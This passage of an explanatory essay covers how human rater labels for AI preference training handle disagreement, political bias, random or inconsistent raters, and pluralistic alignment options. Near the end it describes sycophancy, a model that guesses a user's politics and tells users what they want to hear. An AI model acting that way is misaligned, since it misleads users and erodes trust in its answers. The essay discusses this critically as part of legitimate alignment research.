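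The system is not accurate enough to replace real raters. In a sample of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups only 58% of the time. Its error was also much larger for liberal raters (1.24) than for conservative ones (0.37), so using its predictions to compare the two could be misleading. Fleisig and colleagues warn against assuming that all members of a group agree, and suggest using the predictions to find comments on which to consult more people from that group.

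The same reasoning could apply to political targets. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the difference between liberal and conservative raters' judgments depended on whether a comment was about liberals or conservatives. If Black raters' judgments of an anti-Black slur deserve separate treatment, a conservative might ask for the same for conservative raters when a comment insults conservatives. A developer may have good reasons to refuse, such as the history behind racial slurs, but should state them. Otherwise, the developer's politics can also enter the labels through the choice of which groups get separate treatment.

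### A rater who answers at random

Random labels should be removed because they contain no judgment. If a fifth of the raters choose at random, an answer that everyone else picks 80% of the time will win 74% of comparisons, and its reward gap over the alternative will fall from 1.39 to 1.05. On a scale from 0 to 100, random ratings average about 50, so they make very harmful content look milder and harmless content look more harmful.

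It is hard to tell a rater who answers at random from one with unusual views. Screening raters by how often they agree with others would also remove sincere dissenters, so it is safer to repeat some questions, in the same or slightly different words, and check whether each rater answers consistently. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

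But inconsistency has several causes, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different response to each. They examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart:

| Likely cause | Cases | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| A preference constructed on the spot | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
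| Confusion about the task | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Keep the label |

The researchers sorted these cases by their own judgment. They put all 18 inconsistencies over greetings and similar content in the first row because they could see no reason for anyone to have an opinion about a greeting. Only four of the 44 cases involved questions of value, and none of them went in the first row. The study therefore gives little reason to discard inconsistent labels on political questions as meaningless.

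### How much filtering changes

The paper also reports that, for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. The same work was earlier titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, so this is a single finding even if it appears under both titles.

In a simulation with the PluriHarms ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues first measured each rater's inconsistency by dividing the variance of the rater's marks for prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of that rater's marks. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, using 50 as the dividing line. They did this for the whole pool, the more consistent half and the less consistent half.

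The filter therefore removed half the raters, far more than a careless few. The paper's appendix also gives counts that don't obviously match the headline figure of 18.6%. The more consistent raters reached a different verdict from the whole pool on 17 prompts, and the less consistent raters did so on 11. If the simulation used all 150 PluriHarms prompts, 17 is only about 11%, while the two counts together come to nearly 19%. The 18.6% may therefore include changes from both comparisons, in which case filtering out inconsistent raters has a smaller effect than that figure suggests.

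Careful raters may also score as less consistent on this measure. Two prompts on the same theme can deserve different marks, such as a question about how a school records grades and one about the personal details it holds on pupils. A rater who gives them 10 and 60 will tend to look less consistent than one who gives both 90. This could partly explain why the less consistent raters seemed more lenient. Random marks could also contribute if attentive raters put most of the prompts well above 50.

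Raters' politics did not predict their inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent raters should leave the political balance of the pool roughly unchanged. At best, filtering reduces noise, and a developer would still have to deal with ideology separately. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. A developer could train one model on all the labels and another on the same number of labels from consistent raters, then test both against careful new ratings.

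### One standard or several

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that the idea of a single correct label for each item is a myth, and that disagreement can reveal ambiguous text or badly designed categories as well as rater mistakes. Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" in 2022 for cases in which more than one label is reasonable, to distinguish them from errors.

Their case is strongest when the developer wants to measure the disagreement. If 60% of a community finds an expression offensive, a majority vote records the community as unanimous. Coyne likewise recommends that developers keep the percentage for community standards, but allows a simple yes or no for matters of fact.

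A single standard has advantages too. Users know what to expect, and critics have something definite to criticise. Coyne adds that a single standard keeps responsibility with the developer. If a chatbot harms someone and the company can say its raters decided what counted as harmful, it may be unclear who should answer for the harm.

Coyne also warns about companies that advertise independent judgment or public input but keep control, for instance by dropping raters who disagree with staff. Such a company would appear to share responsibility, but would be harder to hold to account than one that openly imposes its own standard.

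These arguments justify a single standard for facts and house style, and probably for serious safety risks. They are weaker for contested political questions, where a single standard would let a few employees decide which side's answers millions of people see.

### Ways to keep disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect different values. A model can present several reasonable views, let users steer it towards a particular view, or match the distribution of views in a population. Ali and colleagues note that these proposals remain largely theoretical.

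| Approach | What someone who asks whether abortion should be legal gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Several views | One answer that explains the main positions | Someone must decide which positions to include |
| Steering | An answer from the perspective the user chooses | The model may tell users what they want to hear |
| Matching a population | One position, chosen as often as people hold it | Two users may get opposite answers |

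Presenting several views suits questions of value. A developer can check such an answer by asking supporters of each position whether it describes their view fairly, which is more useful than asking partisan raters which answer they prefer. Presenting several views works badly for settled facts, because giving a false claim equal space makes it look credible. It also makes answers longer, and many users will want a recommendation instead.

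Letting users steer the model avoids forcing one balance on everybody, and it can use the separate scores from a per-rater or per-group model. The developer should let users change the emphasis and tone but not the accuracy score. A user who asks for the best conservative argument has chosen that perspective, and might be a liberal preparing for a debate. But a model that guesses the user's politics and adapts without saying so is being sycophantic.

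Matching a population's opinions is useful for simulating a survey, but less so for giving advice. If 60% of adults support a policy, the model would argue for it in 60% of conversations and against it in the rest, so each user would see only one side, chosen by chance. Ordinary tuning also doesn't reliably produce this match, because strong optimisation exaggerates the majority's preference.

A model could instead tell every user that 60% of adults support the policy. This gives people the same information without leaving their answer to chance, and fact-checkers can compare the figure with a poll.

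For a general-purpose chatbot, the best default is probably to explain several views and let users ask for more detail on one. Training either behaviour from preference data requires knowing which raters preferred which answers, so the developer should store each rater's labels before combining them.
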